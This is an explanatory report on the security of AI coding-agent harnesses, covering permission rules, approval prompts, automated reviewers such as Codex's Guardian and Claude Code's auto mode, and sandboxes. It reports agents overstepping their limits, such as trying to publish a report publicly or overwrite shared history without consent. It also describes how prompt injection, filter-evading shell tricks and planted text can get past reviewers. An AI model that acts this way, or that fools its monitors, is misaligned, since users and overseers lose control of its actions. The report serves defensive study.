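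Pi's developers have concluded that a harness cannot prevent injection through instruction files. Pi's security guide generally treats reports of prompt injection as outside the project's responsibility, unless the attacker gains access that the local user didn't already have. It advises running the whole program in a container or virtual machine, with only the files and credentials the task needs. The NCSC has similarly warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

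The near-100% success of adaptive attacks supports Pi's claim that filtering and training offer no guarantee. But the GitHub replay suggests that an inexpensive filter can stop many of the attacks people are trying now, and Pi's users would have to add one themselves.

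## How do permission rules decide which actions run?

Injection filters and labels are meant to keep the model from requesting something harmful. Permission rules apply after the model requests a tool call. The harness checks details such as the command or file path against these rules to decide whether the call may run.

### Which rule wins

Permission rules in Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode have the same three outcomes (forbid, ask and allow), under slightly different names. The tools differ in what happens when two rules match the same action.

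Suppose a developer wants the agent to use Git freely but never push commits to a shared repository. One rule allows every command that begins with "git", and another forbids every command that begins with "git push", so a push matches both rules.

Codex applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, so it refuses the push regardless of the order of the rules. Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority number, according to Google's *Policy engine*, so the developer has to give the prohibition the higher number. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*. If the prohibition comes first in the file, the broader rule below overrides it and the push goes ahead.

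Codex's method is the hardest to get wrong, but it doesn't allow exceptions to a prohibition. A Codex user who forbids all Git commands can't allow even the harmless `git status`, because a prohibition always overrides a permission. Gemini CLI and OpenCode both allow that exception.

Codex has a second kind of rule for files and network addresses, called a permission profile, which was still in beta in mid-2026. When file rules conflict, the one with the more specific path applies, and if they are equally specific, the one that denies access applies. A user can therefore block the whole Documents folder but allow access to one project inside it. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains one of those settings, Codex normally ignores the profile.

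### Who may write a rule

A rule is only useful if the people and programs it restricts can't rewrite it. Gemini CLI handles this by ranking the authors. Its built-in rules have rank 1, extensions 2, projects 3, users 4 and administrators 5. Within each rank, the author can assign a number from 0 to 999, and the harness calculates:

final priority = rank + number / 1000

An extension's rule with the maximum number gets 2.999, so a user's rule with the minimum number, which gets 4.000, still overrides it. As of August 2026, Google had disabled the project rank because of a fault, so rules in a downloaded project had no effect.

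Gemini CLI also ignores the administrator's standard rule folder if ordinary users can write to it. This stops a user from adding rules with the administrator's rank. But if someone gives ordinary users write access by mistake, every company rule stored there stops applying.

Codex reads rules from the user's home folder, the organisation's shared configuration and the project. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it ignores the project's rules until the user trusts the project. Administrators can add rules, but only restrictive ones. The default sandbox also makes the project's Codex settings folder read-only and normally prevents commands from writing to the home folder, so a command can't quietly edit the rules for the next one.

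OpenCode accepts permission rules from the project's own configuration. A user or company can override them with a separate policy, which the harness checks last and which can only deny actions. Without such a policy, the default rules let the agent edit files inside and outside the project, and they do not specifically protect OpenCode's own configuration.

Rules can also fail to carry over from one agent to another. OpenCode lets an agent hand work to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions. A custom subagent uses its own permissions, which can allow actions that its parent's don't. A user who forbids edits for the main agent therefore needs to check which subagents that agent can start.

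### When no rule matches

OpenCode asks the user for permission when no rule matches an action. Under the default settings, a rule always matches, because the first built-in rule allows every action on every resource. The main exception is a rule to ask before OpenCode's file-reading tool reads files whose names end in ".env", where many projects keep passwords. Shell commands have separate rules, and the defaults allow every command.

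By default, Gemini CLI generally runs read-only tools without asking, but asks before using tools that write files or run shell commands. In headless mode, when nobody is present to answer, it treats "ask" as "deny". Users can also write rules that apply only in this mode. If a rule denies a tool outright, Gemini CLI removes that tool from the list it sends to the model.

In Codex, the rule files mainly decide which commands may run outside the sandbox. A command that matches no rule runs inside it, where by default it can write only to the project and temporary folders and can't use the network. The default approval setting is "on-request", which OpenAI describes in its sample configuration as letting the model decide when to ask. This setting would be weak protection by itself, because the model may not recognise a dangerous action, but the sandbox still restricts the command if the model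 doesn't ask.

OpenAI's rules for its own engineers let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and block specific dangerous ones or require approval for them.

### How the harness recognises a command

Many rules compare the beginning of a command with a fixed pattern. This is difficult because one line can contain several commands joined together.

Codex splits a simple shell line into its separate commands, checks each against the rules and applies the strictest result. Permission to add files to a commit therefore doesn't cover a deletion on the same line. If a script uses more complicated shell features, Codex treats the whole script as one command. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, because a rule that allows one command in the script no longer matches. But a rule that forbids one command no longer matches either, so the sandbox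 has to limit the damage.

Codex rule files can include their own test cases. The author lists commands that the rule should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. OpenAI's sample rule covers the command for viewing a pull request. One of its counterexamples inserts an option between the same words, which stops the rule from matching. A separate command reports how a set of rules would treat a given command line. These checks can reveal a mistake before it affects the agent, but only if the author thought to test for it. OpenAI still describes the rule files as experimental.

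Gemini CLI asks for confirmation before running a command that redirects its output, for example into a file, even if a rule allows the command, unless the rule also permits redirection. Its rules for MCP servers can fail without warning if a server's name contains an underscore, because the harness may misread which server a rule refers to. Google tells users to avoid underscores in these names.

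Some decisions also depend on how a tool is labeled. Codex always asks for approval before using an MCP tool labeled destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Gemini CLI's rules can match similar labels, such as one marking a tool as read-only. The MCP server supplies these labels, so a tool can get past a rule if its label is missing or wrong, whether through carelessness or dishonesty.

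OpenCode breaks a shell command into its parts and checks each against the rules. If it can't analyse the command safely, it returns an error instead of running it. OpenCode's documentation described the scanner that does this as an experimental option in late October 2026 and as the built-in one a month later.

According to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*, the security company Adversa AI reported in June 2026 that it could defeat the command filters in ten of eleven open-source agents. The exception was Continue, whose filter interprets commands much as the shell does. Command rules are therefore more useful against accidental errors by the model than against an attacker who has studied the filter.

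### Approval modes

Most users don't want to write rules for every command, so harnesses offer approval modes that change many decisions at once. Gemini CLI has four such modes.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Plan | Reading and research only; the mode is meant to change nothing |
| Default | Reading; most tools that write need approval |
| Auto-edit | Reading and some file edits |
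| YOLO ("you only live once") | All tools |

Gemini CLI builds these modes from the same kind of rules that users write. YOLO mode, for example, adds a high-priority rule that allows every tool. That rule ships with the harness, so it has rank 1, and a user's own rule forbidding a tool should still override it.

Codex has separate settings for when to ask the user and what the sandbox permits, which other tools often combine. A user who selects "never" for approvals gets no prompts but can keep the sandbox, which suits someone who only wants fewer interruptions. The option that OpenAI labels dangerous, also nicknamed YOLO, removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Under the stricter "untrusted" setting, Codex runs only commands it recognises as safe reads and asks about the rest. Users can also have an automated reviewer answer eligible requests for them.

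Mistral Vibe uses profiles, which it calls agents. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes each one as a combination of instructions for the model, a selection of tools and a set of approval rules, so changing the profile changes both the model's instructions and what the harness enforces. Users can adjust the permissions of individual tools, and allow or deny particular shell commands. A project can include its own profiles, which Vibe loads only if the user trusts the folder, so trusting a folder may also affect which actions run without asking.

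OpenCode's "plan" agent resembles Gemini CLI's plan mode but is less strict. Its rules forbid edits outside a folder for plans, but it keeps the general rule that allows everything else, including shell commands, many of which can change files. A user who wants a read-only session would have to restrict the shell too.

A few prohibitions hold in every mode. Hermes refuses a short list of commands even when the user has turned approvals off. Anthropic says that Claude Code still applies the user's own deny rules in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. These rules matter most in the permissive modes, where few other checks remain. But a short list can cover only the most obviously disastrous commands, because a command that deletes an important project folder looks much like one that deletes a temporary folder.

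Pi has no built-in approval prompts or modes, so users who want to approve actions have to install or write an extension.

### How far "always allow" reaches

An approval prompt usually includes an option to stop being asked the same question. The three main designs store very different permissions when the user chooses this option.

When a user adds a command to the allowed list in Codex, Codex saves the rule in the user's home folder, so the rule applies to every project. The rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. A developer who permanently allows the test command in one project could therefore let tests in all later projects run with the developer's full access rights, including tests the agent has just written. Codex may propose the rule itself, and OpenAI advises users to check how much the suggested pattern covers before accepting it.

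OpenCode limits the saved permission to the current project, but the permission may cover more than the command the user approved. If the user always allows a short form of the Git status command, OpenCode may save a rule for every version of it. Some tools propose a pattern that covers everything they can do. A saved permission never overrides a configured prohibition. Rejecting one request also rejects every other request waiting in that session.

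Gemini CLI applies a permanent approval in the mode where the user gave it and in any more permissive mode. An approval given in default mode also applies in auto-edit and YOLO modes, but not in plan mode. An approval given in YOLO mode applies only in that mode, so a choice made in a permissive mode doesn't weaken a stricter one.

### Four actions under the default settings

The table shows how each tool handles four actions when the user is present, has trusted a project under version control, and has added no rules. The entries for Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode come from the developers' documentation, and those for Pi come from Barbaste and colleagues, who read its code.

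| Action | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenCode 2 | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs | Runs, but asks for most .env files | Runs |
| Run the tests | Runs inside the sandbox, without network access | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Delete a folder outside the project | Asks | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Push to a remote repository | Asks, because it needs the network | Asks | Runs | Runs |

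Codex and Gemini CLI both ask before the two riskiest actions. Gemini CLI asks about shell commands in general, so the user gets a prompt for the tests as well as the deletion and has to notice which one is dangerous. Codex asks only when an action needs to go beyond the sandbox. If the project isn't under version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode instead, in which running the tests also needs approval.

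Codex is less restrictive about reading. OpenAI documents ways to block access to particular files, but *Introduction and Control Model*, Duke University's guide for its Codex users, reports that in April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on the computer regardless of the settings. Later versions may behave differently. Until users have tested this, they are safer assuming that the agent can read private files outside the project and that the contents may reach the model service.

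OpenCode's default permission rules depend on the version. Anomaly announced version 2 on 12 October in *OpenCode 2.0* (2026). Version 1 asked before a tool touched anything outside the project and refused to read most .env files. Version 2 lets the agent read and edit files outside the project without asking, but asks before reading most .env files.

Both sets of defaults remain in use because, according to OpenCode's changelog, users choose separately whether to move to version 2. A developer who upgrades could lose a prompt that would have caught a mistaken deletion. But the evidence on the early releases conflicts. Brethof AI's *OpenCode review*, from a small review site that tested version 2.0.29 in mid-October, reports that this version still asked about folders outside the project. The documentation from late October and November clearly states that version 2 doesn't ask. Users can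 restore the prompt with one rule, which is worth adding and testing given the conflicting evidence.

### Why an instruction file is not a permission rule

The harness blocks the push command if a permission rule forbids it, whereas the sentence "never push to the main branch" in AGENTS.md only guides the model.

Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 versions of the same tools and found that harness developers were moving policy on how the agent should behave from prompt text into configuration.

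Users can't always do the same. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of the security rules that developers write in ordinary language have a built-in control to enforce them. The August 2026 study covers 481 public projects containing a CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code's version of AGENTS.md. A program picked out 4,661 lines and sentences with words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model then classified 870 of these as security rules, meaning that breaking them could harm security or privacy, and 144 of those 870 (16.6%) as enforceable by a Claude Code control without extra code.

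The model overestimated how many rules had a matching control. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. Both considered 115 of the passages to be security rules, and they agreed on whether a control existed for 111 of those. After resolving the disagreements, Yan estimated that 4.4% of the rules had a matching control, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. Under a looser standard that one of the practitioners had applied, the estimate was 14.3%.

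The instruction "Never run npm publish", which prohibits releasing a software package, corresponds exactly to a permission rule that blocks that command. No rule corresponds exactly to "Never commit secrets", because Claude Code's rules can check the command that makes a commit but not the contents of the commit. An instruction to publish only when preparing a release also has no matching rule, because rules can't check whether a release is under way.

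The 4.4% figure includes only rules that a control covers in full, including their conditions. In the last example, a developer could make the harness ask a person before every publication, though some of the prompts would be unnecessary. Yan doesn't count this as a match, so more than 4.4% of the rules could get at least partial protection.

The study has other limits. Yan took the projects from search results ranked by relevance, and 58% had no stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. One practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 security rules, of which the word search had found only 63. In a second collection of files, the language model labeled 25.1% of the rules enforceable, but nobody checked those labels by hand. The study also covers only Claude Code. Rules in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also mostly match commands, paths and tool names, so they would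 probably have the same difficulty with contents and conditions, but Yan didn't test them.

The wording did little to help developers tell the two kinds of rule apart. The model found a control for 23% of the rules with "never" and 19% of those with "do not", and the differences between most common wordings were within the margin of error. Claude Code doesn't show which instructions it can enforce either, so a developer may believe that a rule is enforced when it works only if the model follows it. Yan suggests that agents label each rule as either backed by a control or advice.

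Yan also summarises a broader survey by Michael and Roesner, who compared the permission systems in 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, including Claude Code. They found that the commercial products lacked some controls. Researchers have proposed permissions tailored to a particular task and rules that depend on conditions at runtime. Such rules could let an agent publish only when preparing a release, if the harness could reliably detect whether a release was under way.

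## Do people and automated reviewers catch harmful actions?

When a permission rule requires approval, the harness normally shows the requested action to the user and waits for an answer. Some harnesses can send the request to an automated reviewer instead. Either safeguard works only if the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, usually with little information and many requests to review.

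### What informed consent requires

Clicking "approve" is informed consent only if the user has time to read the request, an accurate description of what will happen, enough expertise to understand it, and a real option to refuse.

Suppose an agent fixing a failing test asks to install a missing package. The prompt shows a one-line command but not the installation script it runs, which may be hundreds of lines long. Checking the package properly could take longer than fixing the test by hand. The developer can refuse, but then the test keeps failing, and the agent may soon ask for something similar.

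Approval dialogs may also misdescribe the action they ask a person to approve. According to IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks*, the security company Wiz reported in July 2026 that dialogs in six coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, could make a dangerous change look like a harmless edit. The article quotes no reply from the vendors. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode are not among the six, but that doesn't show that their dialogs are reliable.

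### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts, nearly all of them for harmless actions. Reading each prompt takes effort and almost never changes the answer, so users gradually stop reading them.

Most of the published measurements come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, which is proprietary. These figures also help justify auto mode, an automated reviewer that Anthropic offers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

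These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97 of every 100 concerned harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, which is more informative. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, but they evidently read them.

Anthropic tested more directly whether people catch harmful commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

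The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain this drop, but so might the fact that testers who click through everything reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had little to lose because the code and data weren't theirs, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. An independent study of such developers would be more convincing than this one.

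### How behaviour changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was more than 40% among users with 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

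Users seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can stop an agent that has misunderstood the task, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Part of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some users may simply have been adjusting it to their preferences.

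Many users also switch off prompts permanently. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses all permission prompts.

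OpenAI has found similar behaviour among its own staff, who use the open-source Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One user had permanently allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with its protections off. OpenAI does not report how often people approve prompts, and the developers of the other open-source tools do not appear to have published a figure either.

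### How Codex's automated reviewer works

OpenAI released Auto-review, an automated reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. The reviewer is called Guardian in the code. Auto-review is off by default, so requests go to the user unless the user or an administrator turns it on. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.147.0, released in August, added a command-line option that lets users turn it on without editing the configuration file.

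Guardian reviews only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, such as running a command outside the sandbox or contacting a blocked website. Most actions never reach it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Guardian reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

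For each request, the harness sends Guardian the exact action and a shortened transcript. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the transcript usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Guardian can also run read-only checks to find missing information, but it rarely does.

Guardian has to answer in a fixed format. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, lists the fields in the resulting record as they stood in April:

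| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Status | In progress, approved, denied, aborted |
| Risk level | Low, medium, high, critical |
| User authorization | Unknown, low, medium, high |
| Rationale | Free text |

The two middle fields matter most for the decision. OpenAI's policy allows low-risk and medium-risk actions unless another rule forbids them, and denies all critical-risk actions. It allows a high-risk action only if the user has authorised it clearly enough and no rule forbids it. For example, the agent might be allowed to delete a folder that the user named, but not one it chose itself.

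The fixed format also makes a broken answer easy to detect. The action doesn't run if the harness can't read the answer, the review fails for another reason, or the review times out. After a timeout, the harness notifies the agent that the delay doesn't prove the action is dangerous.

After a refusal, the harness gives the agent Guardian's reasons and tells it not to seek the same result by another route. If Guardian refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50 in the same turn, the harness ends the turn. The second limit covers an agent whose refused requests are mixed with approved ones. Together, the limits restrict how many times an agent can reword a bad request to get it approved.

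After a refusal, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. Guardian reviews the retry, taking the approval into account, and may still refuse it.

OpenAI publishes Guardian's policy in the Codex repository, so users can read the rules and substitute their own, but they can't inspect the model that applies them. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November change to how Guardian reuses its review history, so OpenAI's test results from April describe an older version.

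Other open-source agents have simpler reviewers or none. Barbaste and colleagues report that Hermes can use a second model to approve, deny or escalate a command. OpenHands has the agent's own model rate the risk of each action it proposes, which is a weak check if something has already misled that model. It can also combine this rating with fixed tests for dangerous commands and use the most severe result. Barbaste and colleagues found no model-based risk check in OpenCode or Mistral Vibe.

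### How Claude Code's auto mode differs

Auto mode covers more actions than Guardian because it doesn't depend on a sandbox. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review, but shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project normally do. A user's narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

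The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons at greater length about the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the second, which saves computation.

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removes the results because planted text enters the conversation through them. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

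Withholding the results also keeps the reviewer from checking where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared server, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including the results and the agent's explanations, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions.

In one case, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload of the same report to an internal drive failed. Auto mode's reviewer blocked this and prompted the user for instructions. The task included the internal upload, but nobody had agreed to make the report public.

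After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In headless mode there is nobody to ask, so it ends the run.

Auto mode began as an optional research preview. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. It promised to notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

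### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless one. The table gives the miss rates the two companies have published.

| Reviewer | Test material | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Invented cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Invented prompt injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
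| Codex Auto-review | All invented prompt injections, including deletion and tampering | 9.8% |
| Claude Code auto mode, first published results | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, first published results | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | Invented attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

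The rates don't show which reviewer is better, because each company chose its own tests. The 17% figure comes closest to ordinary use, since those actions came from real sessions at Anthropic. But there were only 52 of those actions, and the reviewer missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It treated an instruction such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

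False alarms were rare. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Its first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions but missed only 6.6% of overeager ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The closest figure from OpenAI is that Guardian refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved, though some of those refusals may have been correct.

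Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct refusals. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and the reviewer performs as auto mode did in the first tests. It would block about eight of the ten harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. Most refusals would be wrong, so a user who often dealt with them might start overruling them out of habit.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose the mode themselves, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

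### Why a small miss rate adds up

A reviewer that misses 10% of harmful actions stops any single one with a probability of 90%. If each decision is independent, the probability that it stops ten in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The probability that at least one gets through is the remainder:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

At auto mode's 17%, the same calculation gives about 84%. An agent may take thousands of actions before it attempts ten harmful ones, so these figures don't describe a typical session. But a single harmful action that gets through may wipe a home folder or leak a password.

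The formula assumes that missing one harmful action doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss the next. This is often false when the misses have the same cause. For example, a planted passage might persuade a reviewer that the project routinely sends files to a certain address. If the agent then requests ten uploads to that address, the passage can mislead the reviewer each time.

In the extreme case, a passage fools the reviewer either every time or never. If 10% of passages work and all ten uploads contain the same one, there is a 10% chance that all ten get through and a 90% chance that none do. If each upload instead had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one getting through would be 65%. An attacker can also test passages in advance and use one that works, so the average miss rate may greatly understate the danger from a prepared attack.

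Two reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. But if the same text misleads both, the second reviewer adds almost nothing.

People and automated reviewers appear to share some blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. No planted text misled the testers here, so the most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands looked harmless to both. Using both reviewers would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

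Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that in July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that material planted in third-party code could get Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program while automatic review was on. The researchers informed both companies, but the article includes no reply from either. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told the magazine he blamed a common setup in which one process can read untrusted material, run commands and reach sensitive systems, restrained only by a model-based check.

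Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July, to test both products. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of attacks on GPT-5.6 in Codex succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. This reduction is large, but much smaller than one would expect from OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate.

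Some of the attacks may never have reached Guardian, because many scenarios used browser tools from an MCP server, and Guardian reviews calls to such tools only if their labels or settings require approval. The test also provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

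OpenAI warns that its testers misled Guardian into approving commands. The company also says that Guardian should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Guardian doesn't review actions.

### Fewer prompts, or approval for every action?

The best argument for having users approve every action is that they know things an automated reviewer doesn't. A developer may know that a file called "old" is the only copy of something important, or that a test database is really in use. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Careful checking is also realistic for short tasks with only a few actions.

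Careful human review of each action is much less realistic over hundreds of actions. In the independent guide *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) argues that Claude Code can now do more than one person can supervise by attention alone. The experiment with testers supports this, even if its exact rates don't carry over to other developers. Frequent approval prompts also give users a reason to write broad rules or choose full access, which removes the protection. Trębacz and colleagues warn of both habits, and they found broad rules even at OpenAI, where people presumably understand the risks better than most.

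The evidence therefore supports using fewer prompts in long tasks, provided that something else restrains the actions that no longer require approval. A sandbox can restrain most routine commands. OpenAI advises users who get too many review requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a specific folder the agent needs to write to. It also advises them to allow narrow commands, such as a particular test runner, instead of a whole programming language. An automated reviewer can then handle most of the remaining requests.

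Agents should still ask the user to decide on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect other people, such as deleting data, publishing a package or changing a live system. These prompts should show the exact target and whether the action can be undone. They should also be rare enough that the user has a reason to read them. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

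## What does a sandbox prevent, and what can be undone?

Permission rules and reviewers can block an action before it runs. A sandbox limits what the action can do while it runs, so it can reduce the harm from an action that should have been blocked. Some harnesses also keep earlier copies of files, so users can recover from damage the sandbox didn't prevent.

### How Codex restricts a command

By default, Codex runs each command with fewer permissions than the user has, and every program the command starts inherits the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples of such programs. The limits therefore apply to test code that nobody has read.

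The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running program, so the wording of the command makes no difference. Rules that restrict only the harness's own tools are easier to get around. In 77 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, shell commands bypassed such rules, for example by printing a file that the file-reading tool was not allowed to open.

Commands can write to the project and to temporary folders, but OpenAI keeps the project's .git folder read-only, along with .codex and .agents if they exist. The .git folder holds the project's history and Git settings, and the other two can hold settings and skills for agents. All three can affect what runs later. For example, a harmful Git setting could take effect when the developer next uses Git outside the sandbox. Protecting .git also keeps a careless deletion from destroying committed work. However,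 committing requires writing to .git, so the agent normally needs approval to commit.

Reading is much less restricted. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the default mode lets Codex read files almost anywhere. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex protects secrets better because it removes them from the environment before the agent starts work.

Commands have no network access by default. Users who turn it on can also enable a filter that allows only the sites they list. Web search is a separate tool that works even when commands are offline. It normally returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so planted text is less likely to reach the model, but it still can.

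### Three operating systems

On macOS, Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. On Linux, it uses Bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the computer. Most of the disk is read-only to the command, which cannot access the network or the user's other running programs. Codex also uses seccomp to restrict the requests a program can make to the operating system's kernel. Some Linux systems block a feature the sandbox needs, and Codex then shows a warning at startup.

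The sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container, a packaged environment with its own files and programs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to turn off Codex's sandbox and rely on the container, but only for projects they trust. Hostile code could still send out anything in the container, including Codex's login.

Windows was harder because it had no sandbox suited to a program that runs arbitrary developer tools. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. His first design restricted writes well. However, it blocked the network only through settings that pointed programs to a dead address, so a program that ignored them could still connect.

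The current design runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses the firewall to block network access for the account meant for offline work. Setting this up requires administrator rights. OpenAI also lists an "unelevated" mode. Wiesen uses that name for his first design, so users who choose this mode shouldn't rely on its network block.

Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox uses a method that Wiesen considered and rejected. Windows can assign trust levels to programs and files, and a program with a low level can't write to files with a higher one. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the harness gives a low level to the files and folders the agent needs to change, and they keep that level after the session. Wiesen objected that any other low-trust program on the computer could then write to the project too.

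### Which tools have a sandbox, and which turn it on

The table shows what Barbaste and colleagues found in the July 2026 source code. The last column also draws on the developers' documentation and on Zhong and colleagues.

| Tool | Isolation available | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows | Yes, though it can ask to run a command outside |
| Gemini CLI | Built in for all three systems, or a container | No |
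| Claude Code (for comparison) | Built in for Linux and macOS | No |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines | Depends on the workspace the user chooses |
| OpenCode | None | No |
| Aider | None | No |
| Mistral Vibe | None | No |
| Pi | None built in; extensions can add it | No |

The study predates OpenCode 2. Pi's October documentation still describes no built-in sandbox, and Google's August documentation still tells users to turn on Gemini CLI's sandbox. Gemini CLI also has a newer sandbox for individual tools. Google explains how to turn it off but not whether it is on by default, so users should check the setting.

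Sandboxes also differ in what they protect. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile confines writes to the project but allows broad reading and network access, so a command could still upload a private key. Claude Code's sandbox restricts network access, but by default it lets commands read stored SSH and cloud credentials. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

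### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The sandbox lets commands write only inside the project, protects .git, and blocks the network. It lets commands read other files, as Codex's default does.

| Possible harm | Does the sandbox stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the home folder | Yes, except for the project | Commands can't write elsewhere |
| Changing the script that runs whenever a terminal opens | Yes | The script is outside the project |
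| Uploading an SSH key from a test script | Yes | The script can't connect to anything |
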